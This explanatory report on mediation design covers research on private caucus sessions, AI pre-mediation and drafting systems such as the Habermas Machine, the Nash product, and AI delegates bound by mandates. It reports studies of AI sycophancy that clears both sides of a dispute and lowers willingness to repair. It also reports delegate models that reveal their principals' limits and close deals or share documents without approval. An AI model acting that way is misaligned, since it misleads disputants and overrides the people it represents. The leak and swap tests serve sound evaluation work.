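Welton and colleagues observed 51 hearings at a dispute centre in western New York, mostly between people who knew each other, such as neighbours, relatives and former friends. Two observers in the room coded what everyone said. In 32 of the 49 hearings with usable recordings, the mediator met each side privately at least once. The table compares the joint and private parts of 27 or 28 of these hearings. Each figure is a share of the parties' or the mediator's statements.

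| | Joint sessions | Private sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Party asks a hostile question | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Party gives information | 47.8% | 54.6% |
| Party proposes something new | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| Party praises themselves | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| Party attacks the opponent's character | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Mediator asks for new ideas | 7.4% | 12.1% |

Each difference is statistically significant on its own, but the researchers tested many behaviours. When they tested the behaviours in groups, only the hostile group differed significantly (p < 0.02), with people more hostile when the other party was absent than when they were present. Problem-solving fell just short of significance (p < 0.09).

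The mediators also behaved differently in private, where they showed a preference for the complainant's position. In joint sessions, they spoke favourably about both sides' positions about equally often. In private, favourable comments about the complainant's position rose from 0.7% to 1.4% of the mediator's statements, while those about the respondent's position fell from 0.65% to 0.45% (p < 0.06), whichever party was in the room. Complainants may have had stronger cases, or mediators may have found it easier to sympathise with someone who claimed to be a victim.

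Studies of outcomes have produced mixed results. *Antecedents and Characteristics of Caucusing in Community Mediation* (Welton, Pruitt and colleagues, 1992) examined 73 cases at two centres and found no link between private sessions and the likelihood or quality of agreement.

For Maryland Judiciary's *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation*, researchers followed civil cases that went to mediation or a settlement conference on the day of trial. They surveyed the participants before and after, coded what happened in the room, and checked court records a year later. People who spent a larger share of the time in private sessions were more likely to say that the mediator had pressured them and controlled the outcome, and less likely to be satisfied. Their cases were also more likely to return to court for enforcement within 12 months.

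The Maryland Judiciary's companion study of 135 child custody cases, *Effectiveness of Mediator Strategies in Custody Mediation*, found more mixed results. Parents who spent more of the mediation in private sessions were more likely to say that the mediator respected them and didn't take sides. But they also became more hopeless about the situation and less likely to believe they could work with the other parent.

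The Dutch results are more favourable to private sessions. Swaab and Brett (2007), in *Caucus with Care*, collected questionnaires from mediators after 1,381 labour and family mediations. Private sessions held before the parties met were associated with more settlements and less personal conflict afterwards. They worked best when the mediator used them to build trust. Using them to push a settlement proposal was associated with more conflict afterwards and no greater chance of settlement.

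Wissler and Hinshaw (2024), in *Comparing Joint Session and Caucus Outcomes*, surveyed more than 1,000 mediators in eight American states. Most of the differences between cases that opened with a joint session and cases that opened with private ones shrank or disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how much the participants had discussed and for features of the case, such as how angry the parties were at the start. People who spent some time together were still more likely to repair their relationship at least partly, though this difference also shrank. Hinshaw adds in *CPR Awards*, a post on the dispute-resolution blog Indisputably, that anger or hostility increased in only 3% to 6% of opening joint sessions. That weakens the case for separating people merely as a precaution.

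### Why the studies disagree

None of these researchers assigned private sessions at random, and mediators tend to hold them when things are going badly. In the 1988 New York hearings, arguments meant to persuade made up 28% of the parties' early statements in cases where the mediator later met them separately, compared with 14% in other cases. The 1992 study found that mediators were more likely to use private sessions when the parties had a history of escalation and were hostile in the hearing. Comparing mediations with many and few private sessions therefore partly means comparing more and less hostile disputes.

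Adjusting for such differences helps, but it can hide a real effect. If people discuss more because they are in the same room, discussion is part of how a joint session works. An analysis that holds the amount of discussion constant will leave out that benefit.

The studies also differ in that the Dutch mediators reported on meetings held before the mediation, while the Maryland participants reported on mediations that varied in how much time was spent in private sessions. A mediator may consider a settlement a success even though the parties remember being pressured into it. The Dutch results suggest that what the mediator does in private sessions probably matters more than whether they are held.

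It seems sensible for an operator to hold the private sessions early, use them to understand each party, and not press anyone to settle in them. If the two people have to keep dealing with each other, as parents do, they should also spend some time talking together.

### An AI that prepares one party at a time

Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, built an AI for pre-mediation, the private preparation before the parties meet. Human mediators often skip this stage. In a survey Bergen and Kraus cite, 34% skipped it in civil cases and 61% in family cases.

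Their system has four modules, all running on GPT-4o. One estimates the person's priorities and mood from the conversation so far. Another writes the next message, working through eight phases that include exploring preferences, weighing trade-offs and considering how the others see things. A third, the critic, approves or rejects each message before the person sees it. The last writes a report for a human mediator after the conversation. The system talks to one party and has no information about the others' preferences, so an operator could run a copy for each party at the same time.

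In the first study, 38 students spent eight to ten minutes preparing for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to the AI and 18 to professional mediators. On a five-point scale, average trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with a human. The AI estimated the students' preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the human mediators.

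These results are encouraging but limited. No group prepared alone, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the dispute for ten minutes. The reported averages are also more consistent with 15 and 11 respondents than with 20 and 18, which suggests that some ratings are missing.

The study also found that the AI affirmed what the student had said in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the human mediators. Students who talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important afterward (a rise of 0.20), while those who talked to a human rated them as less important (a fall of 0.36). The rise is a problem because people who care more about every issue have less room to trade. The critic rejected only 2.6% of the AI's messages, probably because each affirming remark looked harmless on its own.

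Bergen and Kraus then wrote a "neutral" version of the instructions, which told the AI to limit its affirmation, challenge vague answers and ask how likely the person's plan was to succeed. They also let the critic issue a warning as an intermediate verdict and gave it stricter grounds for rejection. With 22 new students, affirming messages fell to 16.8% and the critic intervened in 22.2% of cases. Trust still rose, from 3.00 to 3.41, but the increase was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.21).

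"Neutral" here means less flattering to the one person in the conversation, not impartial between the roommates, whom the AI never heard from. The paper gives no importance ratings for the second study, so it is unclear whether less affirmation made anyone more flexible. No one went on to a real negotiation, so the experiment can't show whether the preparation would lead to better agreements.

### Separate instances do not cure sycophancy

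Giving each party a separate instance helps with secrets, but it doesn't solve the problem of whom the AI serves. Two instances of the same model have the same training and habits, including a learned tendency to please the user, and each now gets only its own user's side of the dispute.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, tested whether models tell both people in a conflict that they were not at fault. They took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had cleared the poster in every case. GPT-4o retold each story from the other person's point of view, and the researchers gave both versions separately to 11 models and asked for a one-word verdict. On average, the models cleared both people in 48% of conflicts, with rates from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for a small Llama model.

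Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on newer models with 1,000 of these pairs. They used both the consumer apps and the API, which developers use to build their own products. They entered each prompt in a new conversation, as would happen if the buyer and the seller each had their own instance. The table shows how often the model cleared both sides.

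| Model | Consumer app | API |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic in the app than through the API, but DeepSeek was much more sycophantic through the API. An operator choosing a model therefore has to test the version that the parties will use.

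This measure is imperfect because the retelling may have added excuses that the real person didn't have, and a model that hears only one account may reasonably believe it. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) found lower rates in DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Still, the paired test suits mediation better than ELEPHANT's scores for single replies, which, as *FIGS* (2026) points out, count warmth as sycophancy. A mediator can be warm to both parties, but it shouldn't tell both that they are in the right. If it does, the effect on the dispute is much the same whether the cause is flattery or missing information.

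That effect can be substantial. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, participants read about a conflict in which most people had judged the narrator to be wrong, then imagined being the narrator and receiving an AI's reply. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI for eight rounds. The AI was sycophantic for half of them.

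| Sycophantic compared with non-sycophantic AI | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

Repair here includes apologising, putting things right or changing one's own behaviour. The live experiment is more like a private session, and its effects were smaller, about half a point on a seven-point scale for repair. But in a mediation, both parties can be affected. If the buyer and the seller each come out of their private sessions a little more certain and a little less willing to apologise, the sessions have moved them further apart.

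Operators won't see this in users' ratings. Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted that AI more and were more willing to use it again. An operator who asks only whether people liked their private session may choose the more harmful mediator.

A party may also use the AI's approval as ammunition against the other party. In *Turning to ChatGPT for relationship advice could push couples further apart* (2026), therapists warn that quoting a chatbot against a partner makes the partner feel outnumbered. This feeling would be worse if the chatbot were supposed to be mediating for both of them.

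The simplest remedy is for the AI to give no verdicts during intake. It can still ask the buyer what the listing said and how the seller might describe the same events. Cheng and Lee's team found that their sycophantic AI mentioned the other person and their perspective less often, so questions about the other side may be particularly useful. Rewriting the account in the third person seems to do little. In the ELEPHANT tests, it lowered GPT-4o's rate of clearing both sides of blame only from 40% to 35%, and the rate for a large Llama model barely changed.

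The operator can run a swap test for the problem by having both instances read both accounts and checking whether each suggests a refund that favours its own user.

### Adri, a working example

Adri is an AI mediator from Dyspute.ai for small disputes such as unreturned deposits and missing refunds. Adri's founder, Renee Jackson, says in Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri* that it first interviews each party in a private chat about what happened, which documents matter and what a resolution would look like. She adds that it gives no legal analysis.

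Adri then makes a non-binding settlement proposal straight away. Human mediators often do this only after hours of bargaining, and Jackson wanted to avoid the manoeuvring over who makes the first offer. The parties vote to accept or reject the proposal. They can then vote on revised proposals, change the terms or make counteroffers at their own pace. Each side sees how the other voted, but not the other's private feedback to Adri.

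Visible votes are simple and transparent, but they reveal information about each party's limits. Suppose Adri proposes a half refund, and the seller votes yes while the buyer votes no. The buyer now knows that the seller would pay half and can push for more. A seller who foresees this may vote against a deal they would otherwise accept. Human mediators usually avoid this problem by keeping the votes secret unless both sides accept.

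Adri is a shared mediator, regardless of which instances handle the intake, because the step that writes its proposal draws on both parties' information. The first version had no human involvement, and many testers said they would feel more comfortable with some. The company now sells the system to professional mediators, who serve as a check on it. They can read everything, including the private chats and feedback, and can step in when they choose.

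Jackson suggests that a mediator with hundreds of cases can leave the smooth ones alone and attend to those that stall. That is a sensible use of time, but it could miss unfair settlements. If Adri's proposals tended to favour sellers, and buyers accepted them anyway, those cases wouldn't stall. The supervisor should therefore also review a random sample of settled cases. The company's pilot programmes had only begun to produce case data at the time of the interview, so there are no published results yet on how often Adri's cases settle or on what terms.

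### Testing for leaks

A leak test plants a harmless, easily recognised fact in one party's session and looks for it in the other's. It works as follows.

1. Choose a fact that has nothing to do with the dispute and that nobody would guess. A simulated buyer might mention that the nephew has a tortoise named Admiral.
2. Have the buyer ask the AI to keep this private, and leave it off the list of things that may cross over.
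3. Run the seller's session with a simulated seller who first talks normally, then asks what the buyer said, then presses for details. The session should be long, since models in Muses-Bench leaked more as conversations went on.
4. Search everything the seller receives, including proposals and summaries, for the name and for paraphrases such as "the boy's pet".
5. Repeat the test without planting the fact, to see how often the search raises a false alarm.
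6. Exchange the roles and plant a different fact in the seller's session.

A few runs without a leak are weak evidence that leaks are rare. If no leak appears in n runs, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. Thirty runs without a leak are therefore compatible with a leak in one conversation out of ten, and lowering that limit to one in a hundred takes about 300 such runs.

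If the instances are separate and only fixed fields pass between them, even one leak points to a software fault, such as shared memory or a misdirected document. When a single instance reads both transcripts, the secret is safe only as long as the model withholds it, and no number of runs without a leak can guarantee that it will do so with a more persistent seller.

The AI can also use a secret without repeating it. To test for this, the operator should change a private fact that does matter. In one set of runs, the buyer confides that a partial refund would be enough, and in the other, that only a full refund will do. Everything the buyer has agreed to share stays the same, including any answer about whether the limits overlap. The seller should then receive the same mix of proposals in both sets. If the AI proposes a partial refund to the seller more often when the buyer has said it would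 be enough, it is using the secret.

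## Drafting an agreement from what each person writes alone

In one of the jersey disputes that Hale and Gratch recorded, the seller offered a full refund if the buyer sent the jersey back, and the buyer agreed. But the buyer refused to apologise "unless you admit your mistake". The seller replied that they didn't negotiate with such customers, and the buyer walked away. Individual input collection prevents exchanges like this, because each party writes alone and an AI drafts the agreement.

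The best-tested system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built to help small groups find common ground on political questions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, on their reading, held that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Their participants discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They didn't stand to lose money, so the results are only a partial guide to the jersey dispute.

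### How the Habermas Machine works

A group usually has five members and spends about 15 minutes on each question.

1. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion privately, in 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate statements, each meant to express something the whole group could endorse.
3. A smaller model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the 16 candidates.
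4. A program holds a simulated election, counting the predicted rankings as votes, and keeps the winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has several winners to show.
5. The people rank these statements themselves, and the same counting rule picks one.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of it.
7. The AI drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and selects among them as before.
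8. The people rank the revised statements, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

People write their own opinions here, whereas in Habermolt, a later system, AI agents write for them.

The counting rule is the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. If three of five people rank statement A above statement B, A beats B. When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method gives priority to the wins with the largest majorities. It also handles near-copies well, which matters because a language model may write ten versions of nearly the same statement. If each person voted for only one statement, supporters of those ten could split their votes and let a less popular statement win.

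*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to people's endorsement of the statements. The small predicting model, trained on people's actual rankings, outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model without that training. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and current models may well do better. An operator can check by comparing their predicted rankings with those that people give in step 5.

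### What the experiments found

The experiments took place in 2023 and involved 5,734 people in the UK. These were the main ones:

| Experiment | People | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| AI against human mediators | 439 | People preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time |
| Full process, run with three sets of people | 1,692 | People preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time |
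| Revision with and without the critiques | 245 | People ranked the revised statements higher when the AI had seen the critiques |
| Rating each other's opinions, with no group statement | 372 | Groups stayed as divided as before |
| Online citizens' assembly, demographically representative | 200 | Groups became less divided, as in the full process |

The human mediators were ordinary participants who received some training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. A 56% preference for the AI's statements is a modest advantage over motivated amateurs, though the AI wrote them in seconds rather than minutes. The AI's statements were also longer (an average of 126 words, compared with 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length.

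A separate group of 155 raters found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The AI therefore has no proven advantage on the two qualities a disputant would probably care about most.

The researchers measured division by the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A group that splits four to one has a gap of 60 points, and a wider gap means less division. After the full process, the gap grew by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share with unanimous views rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Just reading the others' opinions had no such effect, so the group statement seems to matter. But opinions converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won, which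 suggests that the procedure explains at least some of the change. Group members never talked to each other directly, so the experiments can't show whether drafting works better than a conversation.

Tessler and colleagues also estimated whose views the statements reflected. They used a program that converts text into numbers to place each opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". People with the minority view made up 29% of group members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The measure is rough, since a text's place on the line explained only 41% of the variation in the positions people reported. Still, critiques seem to shift a draft towards the views of people who were unhappy with it. In a two-person dispute, this could reward whichever party complains more.

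The people themselves, however, tended to move toward the majority. The majority side grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority side grew in 20% to 26%.

In the citizens' assembly, every group discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. For example, support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. These shifts would be worrying if the AI had caused them, so the researchers checked whether groups moved further towards a position when the AI's statements for them leaned that way. They found no significant link (p = 0.15), which makes it less likely that the AI steered opinion but doesn't rule it out.

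### What separate input does for fairness

When people write separately, no one can interrupt or get the last word, and all contributions have the same form and word limit. Each person then judges the draft, so anyone the AI has misunderstood can object before agreeing to anything.

Tessler and colleagues call their system a caucus mediator because each person writes to it privately. Unlike the AI in a private session, it doesn't chat with anyone. The buyer and the seller will both read whatever it writes, so it has no chance to tell each of them separately that they are in the right.

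Some inequality remains. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that the predicting model may misread people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain themselves. The simulated election would then count votes that those people wouldn't have cast. The paper suggests letting people see and correct their predicted rankings. The drafting model also has to read one account before the other, and reading order affects some AI judges' decisions. Since the model writes 16 drafts, an operator can put the buyer's account first for eight of them and the seller's first for the other eight.

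The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, either. In a shared conversation, the buyer could correct a false claim about the listing at once. When each person writes alone, the buyer may not learn of the claim until it appears in the draft, or ever, if it influences the draft without appearing there. It would be sensible to let both sides see and correct the factual part of each other's account before the draft is written.

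Whoever chooses the question also has influence. Palomo Hernández pointed out in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that an AI had generated the political questions from the designers' own examples, and that the designers then removed those they thought might provoke offensive comments. In the jersey experiment, the agenda of four issues left out returning the jersey, although that was the seller's condition for a full refund in the dispute above. Both parties should be able to add issues before anyone scores anything.

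Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a way to trace whose words shaped each clause. The operator removes one person's contribution, has the AI write the clause again and checks what changes. If the refund clause stays the same without the buyer's account, that account probably had little effect on it. The operator should repeat this several times, because an AI's wording can vary between runs even when the input is the same. Participants could also challenge clauses that misrepresent them, and people would have to ratify the final text. Zaghouani presents this as a blueprint for others to test.

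### Agreeing on a text without talking

Critics object that endorsing a text is not the same as deliberating. Palomo Hernández notes that participants only write twice and evaluate twice, always alone. They never have to defend a view or answer an argument. The process takes their preferences as given, whereas deliberation should give people a chance to reconsider what they want. Palomo Hernández adds that for Habermas, people who deliberate must be open to agreement but need not reach it.

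Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that the most meaningful democratic work happens in the friction between people. The 2024 experiments measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to respect or trust one another.

Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2024, when they wrote that a group statement can set out a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair, even if they still disagree. In 2026 they accepted that the format largely lacks trust, empathy and reciprocity, and that resolving a conflict may depend more on these than on agreeing on a document. But they also cited surveys in which participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome, almost never felt unwanted pressure and often said they had learned about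 other viewpoints.

The surveys address worries about pressure better than worries about trust, since a person can feel heard and still distrust the opponent. How much that matters depends on the dispute. A buyer and a seller who will never deal with each other again may just want to settle the refund. Two parents will have to handle future disagreements too, and this process gives them no practice in talking to each other.

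Letting a statement record disagreement also causes a problem when money is at stake. The buyer and the seller could both endorse the sentence "The buyer believes a refund is due, and the seller does not", but it doesn't settle whether the seller must pay the refund. An operator who measures only endorsement would count it as a success.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that drafts of this kind should guide a group's reflection rather than become binding decisions. Between two disputants, the danger is smaller because a draft binds nobody until both accept it. But Sætra warns that people may examine a text less critically if they believe the AI is neutral, and a party who mistakes the draft for a verdict may accept it for that reason alone. Showing the runner-up alongside the chosen draft, with the rule used to choose between them, would make this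 mistake less likely.

### Two people have no majority

In a group of five, an election can find the draft that most people prefer. With only two people, any disagreement about which of two drafts is better ends in a tie, so an election can eliminate a draft only if another is better for one person and no worse for the other.

In the jersey dispute, this leaves too many options. Suppose the buyer and the average seller rank all 48 packages by their points, with a partial refund counting as half and nobody losing points for apologising. The Schulze method eliminates 41 packages, including every one in which somebody doesn't apologise, and leaves the other seven tied. Those seven range from one that gives the buyer all 100 of their points to one that gives the seller all 100 of theirs, so whatever breaks the tie decides the dispute.

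To choose between the seven, the operator needs to know how strongly each party feels. A ranking records only the order of preferences, so the operator has to ask for scores. But systems that compare the strength of people's preferences may be more vulnerable to anyone who dramatically overstates a like or dislike, as Tessler and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper.

### The Nash product

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for two people who must agree on one of several deals. For each deal, take what each party would gain compared with having no deal, and multiply the two gains:

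Nash product = (buyer's points − buyer's points with no deal) × (seller's points − seller's points with no deal)

The rule considers only deals that both parties prefer to no deal, and it picks the one with the largest product. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, both sides scored zero if they reached no deal, so the product is one side's score times the other's. The table shows the seven tied packages, all of which include both apologies.

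| Refund | Reviews removed | Buyer | Seller | Total | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Seller's only | 100 | 15.1 | 115.1 | 1,510 |
| Full | Both | 86 | 45.4 | 131.4 | 3,904 |
| **Full** | **Buyer's only** | **70** | **61.1** | **131.1** | **4,277** |
| Partial | Both | 57.5 | 64.85 | 122.35 | 3,729 |
| Partial | Buyer's only | 41.5 | 80.55 | 122.05 | 3,343 |
| None | Both | 29 | 84.3 | 113.3 | 2,445 |
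| None | Buyer's only | 13 | 100 | 113 | 1,300 |

The rule chooses a full refund, with the buyer's review removed and the seller's left up. The agreement with the highest total points would instead remove both reviews, but its total is only 0.3 points higher. Removing the seller's review is worth 16 points to the buyer, while keeping it is worth 15.7 to the seller.

The product of the two parties' points depends on proportional changes, so it favours balance. Compared with removing both reviews, leaving the seller's review up lowers the buyer's points by about 19% and raises the seller's by about 35%, so the product rises. Moving from there to a partial refund with both reviews removed would lower the buyer's points by another 18% and raise the seller's by only 6%, so the product would fall.

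A predecessor of the Habermas Machine tried another rule, which considers only the most dissatisfied person. That rule would choose the same package here, since every other package leaves the worse-off party with fewer than 61.1 points. But unlike the Nash product, it assumes that a point means the same to the buyer as to the seller. If the buyer had divided 200 points among the issues instead of 100, every Nash product would double and the same package would win. If the two parties' points were added instead, the buyer's wishes would count twice as much.

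### What happens without a deal

The answer changes if walking away is worth something. Outside the laboratory, where the seller would keep the money and both reviews would stay up, no deal is worth 54.6 points to the seller and 14 to the buyer. Three of the seven packages are then worse than no deal for one party, and the products of the other four look quite different:

| Refund | Reviews removed | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Nash product |
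|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Buyer's only | 56 | 6.5 | 364 |
| Partial | Both | 43.5 | 10.25 | 446 |
| **Partial** | **Buyer's only** | **27.5** | **25.95** | **714** |
| None | Both | 15 | 29.7 | 446 |

The full refund has become a partial one, although neither party's priorities have changed. If the parties could agree on any percentage, and each valued the refund in proportion to its size, the rule would set the refund at about 59%.

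This result reflects the seller's stronger bargaining position, but it may not be fair. If the seller did send the wrong jersey, the seller's ability to keep the money is part of the buyer's complaint. The Nash product doesn't depend on who is right, but the operator can account for that through the no-deal outcome. If a marketplace will rule on the refund when the parties fail to agree, its likely ruling is a better starting point than the seller keeping everything. Whoever estimates that ruling can strongly influence the settlement, so both parties should be able to see and dispute the estimate.

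### Turning preferences into scores

Most people can't say how many points an apology is worth to them. Mediator.ai, which launched in April 2026, estimates such values indirectly. Its founder explains in *Show HN*, a launch post on the forum Hacker News, that an AI interviews one party about their preferences, and that party invites the other to do the same. In the founder's experience, language models are poor at scoring a draft agreement but good at comparing two drafts, so the service estimates each party's scores from such comparisons. A genetic algorithm, which keeps the best drafts and then varies and combines them, searches for an agreement that both are likely to accept. The approach is based on Nash's bargaining theory, and either party can reject the result.

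A common way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Tessler and colleagues used in training their predicting model. It gives drafts A and B the scores u_A and u_B, chosen to fit this formula:

chance that the person prefers A to B = e^(u_A) / (e^(u_A) + e^(u_B))

Adding ten to every score leaves all the chances unchanged. Comparing drafts only with each other therefore shows how far apart their scores are, but not how much better each draft is than no deal, which is needed to calculate the Nash product. An operator who uses this method should include "no deal" among the options the AI compares.

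The AI may also guess wrong about what a party would prefer. The parties can check its guesses by making a few of the comparisons themselves. The Habermas Machine and the Nash product both rely on people reporting their preferences sincerely, and a party who understands the rule may have reason to misreport them.

### Running the process for two people

The Habermas Machine needs some changes before two disputants can use it. One workable version goes like this:

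1. Both parties agree on the list of issues, including any that either wants to add, and on the rule for choosing a package.
2. Each writes an account alone, answering the same questions within the same word limit. Each also scores the issues and says what they would do if there were no deal.
3. An ordinary program calculates the Nash product for every package and picks the largest.
4. The AI writes the chosen package up as an agreement.
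5. Both parties write a critique, even if one of them is satisfied. The AI may improve the wording, but the terms change only if someone corrects a score, a fact or the no-deal outcome, and the program then calculates again.
6. Each party accepts or rejects the agreement without seeing the other's answer.

Not letting the AI change the terms in step 5 prevents the draft from gradually favouring the party who complains more, but it also makes the process rather rigid. If a critique contains a new idea, such as store credit instead of a refund, the parties have to add it to the list and score it.

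Before the agreement takes effect, the operator should ask each party separately what they have to do and by when. If the buyer expects the refund before returning the jersey and the seller expects the jersey first, they have accepted the same text but understood it differently.

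## Instructing a delegate and checking that it speaks for its person

A delegate bargains for its person as well as writing for them. Because it serves only one party, it is clear whom it represents, and it can keep the buyer's limit secret without wronging anyone it serves.

Delegation also adds two problems. First, the delegate may misread the buyer, who isn't in the conversation and may not notice. Second, the buyer no longer hears from the seller directly, and so loses a chance to reconsider what they want. People's priorities can shift during a dispute, as those of Hale and Gratch's participants did. For example, a buyer who reads the seller's explanation may come to care less about an apology.

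### From interview to approval

Delegation has five steps:

1. An AI interviews the party about what happened, what they want and why, and what they will do if there is no deal.
2. It writes up the answers as a mandate, and the party corrects it.
3. The party sets limits on what the delegate may reveal and how much it may concede.
4. The delegate negotiates, and consults the party when an offer or a new fact falls outside the mandate.
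5. The party reads the exact terms and approves or rejects them before anything binds.

For simple trades, the interview can be short. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, each person's agent got its instructions from a chat with Claude about items, asking prices and negotiating style. A dispute needs a longer interview, because a party's reasons can open up other solutions. *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), a collection of disputes over a jersey, asked participants to justify in a sentence the points they gave each issue. One wanted to keep a bad review up because the other party would "defraud others". If a buyer has that reason, a corrected listing might satisfy them as well as the review does, but a delegate given only the points would never suggest it.

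The interviewer also hears only one side. In KODIS, the buyer was told that the website clearly offered a Kobe Bryant jersey, and the seller was told that it clearly named no player. Each would confidently give a delegate an account that contradicts the other's, so the interviewer should ask what the party can prove. It should also avoid telling them that they are in the right, for the same reasons as in a private session.

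### A mandate for the jersey buyer

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) describes a useful structure for a mandate. The delegate may accept deals above one threshold on its own, must refuse deals below a second, lower threshold, and must ask its person about anything in between. The sample below uses the average buyer's points and assumes that a buyer who walks away gets 14 points because the review stays up.

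> I paid $75 for a Kobe Bryant jersey and received one for another player. I remember the listing naming Bryant, but I have no screenshot, so don't say that I can prove it. Out of 100 points, a full refund is worth 57 to me (half a refund counts as half), removal of the seller's review 16, keeping my own review up 14, and an apology 13. I want my review up to warn other customers, so tell me if the seller offers to correct the listing. You may provisionally accept any deal worth 70 points or more. Ask me about anything between 14 and 70, and refuse anything worth 14 or less. Open by asking for everything on my list, and offer to take down my review before you settle for less than a full refund. Don't present a preference as a fixed condition. You may share the order confirmation and photographs. Keep my points, my limits and my nephew's illness private, and don't confirm or deny guesses about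 them. Come back to me if the seller disputes the facts or proposes something new, and show me the seller's own words. Nothing binds me until I have approved the exact terms.

These instructions let the delegate provisionally accept 16 of the 48 possible packages and require it to ask about 26 and refuse 6. Liu's agents could conclude deals above the upper threshold without asking, but for a single dispute, a final check takes the buyer a minute and seems worth keeping.

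The ban on confirming guesses matters because a delegate can give away a limit without stating it. *Loyal Agents* (2026) includes a sample instruction not to "reveal, confirm, narrow, or imply" private information that would give the other side an advantage. If the seller asks whether half would be enough and the delegate replies that half is worth discussing, the delegate has narrowed the range of possible limits. It can instead repeat its last offer or make another that the mandate allows.

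### How well models keep to a mandate

Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as delegates in negotiations over refunds, bills, deposits, sales and similar matters. Each model had a written mandate and could consult a simulated principal. In 28% of situations the mandate protected certain documents, and in 30% the principal raised the minimum partway through. The other side followed the same fixed script for every model.

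A negotiation counted as a faithful success if it reached the right outcome, which was sometimes no deal, and the delegate stayed within its limits, asked when it should have and kept its principal's secrets. The models succeeded in 6% to 75% of negotiations. A simple rule-based program succeeded in 92%, so the task was feasible. Of the agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach, which an operator who counted only settlements would have missed.

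The models were better at respecting a limit than at hiding it. They accepted a deal below the limit in 1% to 26% of negotiations, but revealed the limit to the other side in 2% to 80%. In one case, an internet provider had offered a $140 credit, and the delegate asked for $165. It then added that its client would file a complaint unless they agreed on at least $145, which was the client's limit. They settled on $145.

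To measure the harm from such a slip, Liu added one sentence stating the limit to a delegate's first message. In negotiations that otherwise ended in a deal without disclosure, this lowered two models' results by about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is a deal exactly at the limit and 1 is the best a faithful delegate could achieve. The scripted opponent always exploits a disclosed limit, which current AI opponents often fail to do, so the usual loss is probably smaller.

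In 2% to 23% of negotiations, a delegate made an agreement or shared a document without the required approval. After the principal raised the minimum, 13% of agreements met only the old minimum. When a mandate changes, giving the delegate a complete new version is therefore safer than sending a correction that it has to combine with the old text.

In another test on one model, listing the delegate's duties in its instructions didn't significantly change faithful success. Software designed to block unapproved agreements stopped nearly all of them, but it didn't stop the delegate from revealing secrets. The approval rule should therefore be in the software as well as the mandate. Liu tested no leading commercial models and ran most of the open models with reasoning switched off, so the strongest current models may well do better.

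### What counts as faithful representation

A delegate can obey every line of a mandate and still not want what its person wants. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose a formal test for this. Their subject is the digital representative, an AI that takes a particular person's place in a group decision. They argue that it need not use the person's words, because many differences in wording have no effect on the result. But small differences that do matter can build up over several turns. The test therefore compares outcomes:

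gap = difference between the expected payoff when the person takes part and the expected payoff when the representative does

One way to measure how well a delegate represents its person is to compare the value of the outcomes the delegate reaches with the value of those the person would have reached, on average. The measure is the largest gap across all the decision processes and ways of valuing outcomes under consideration, so a perfect representative has a gap of zero. If the buyer would on average have reached a deal worth 70 points and the delegate reaches one worth 57.5, the gap is 12.5, even if the delegate sounds like the buyer.

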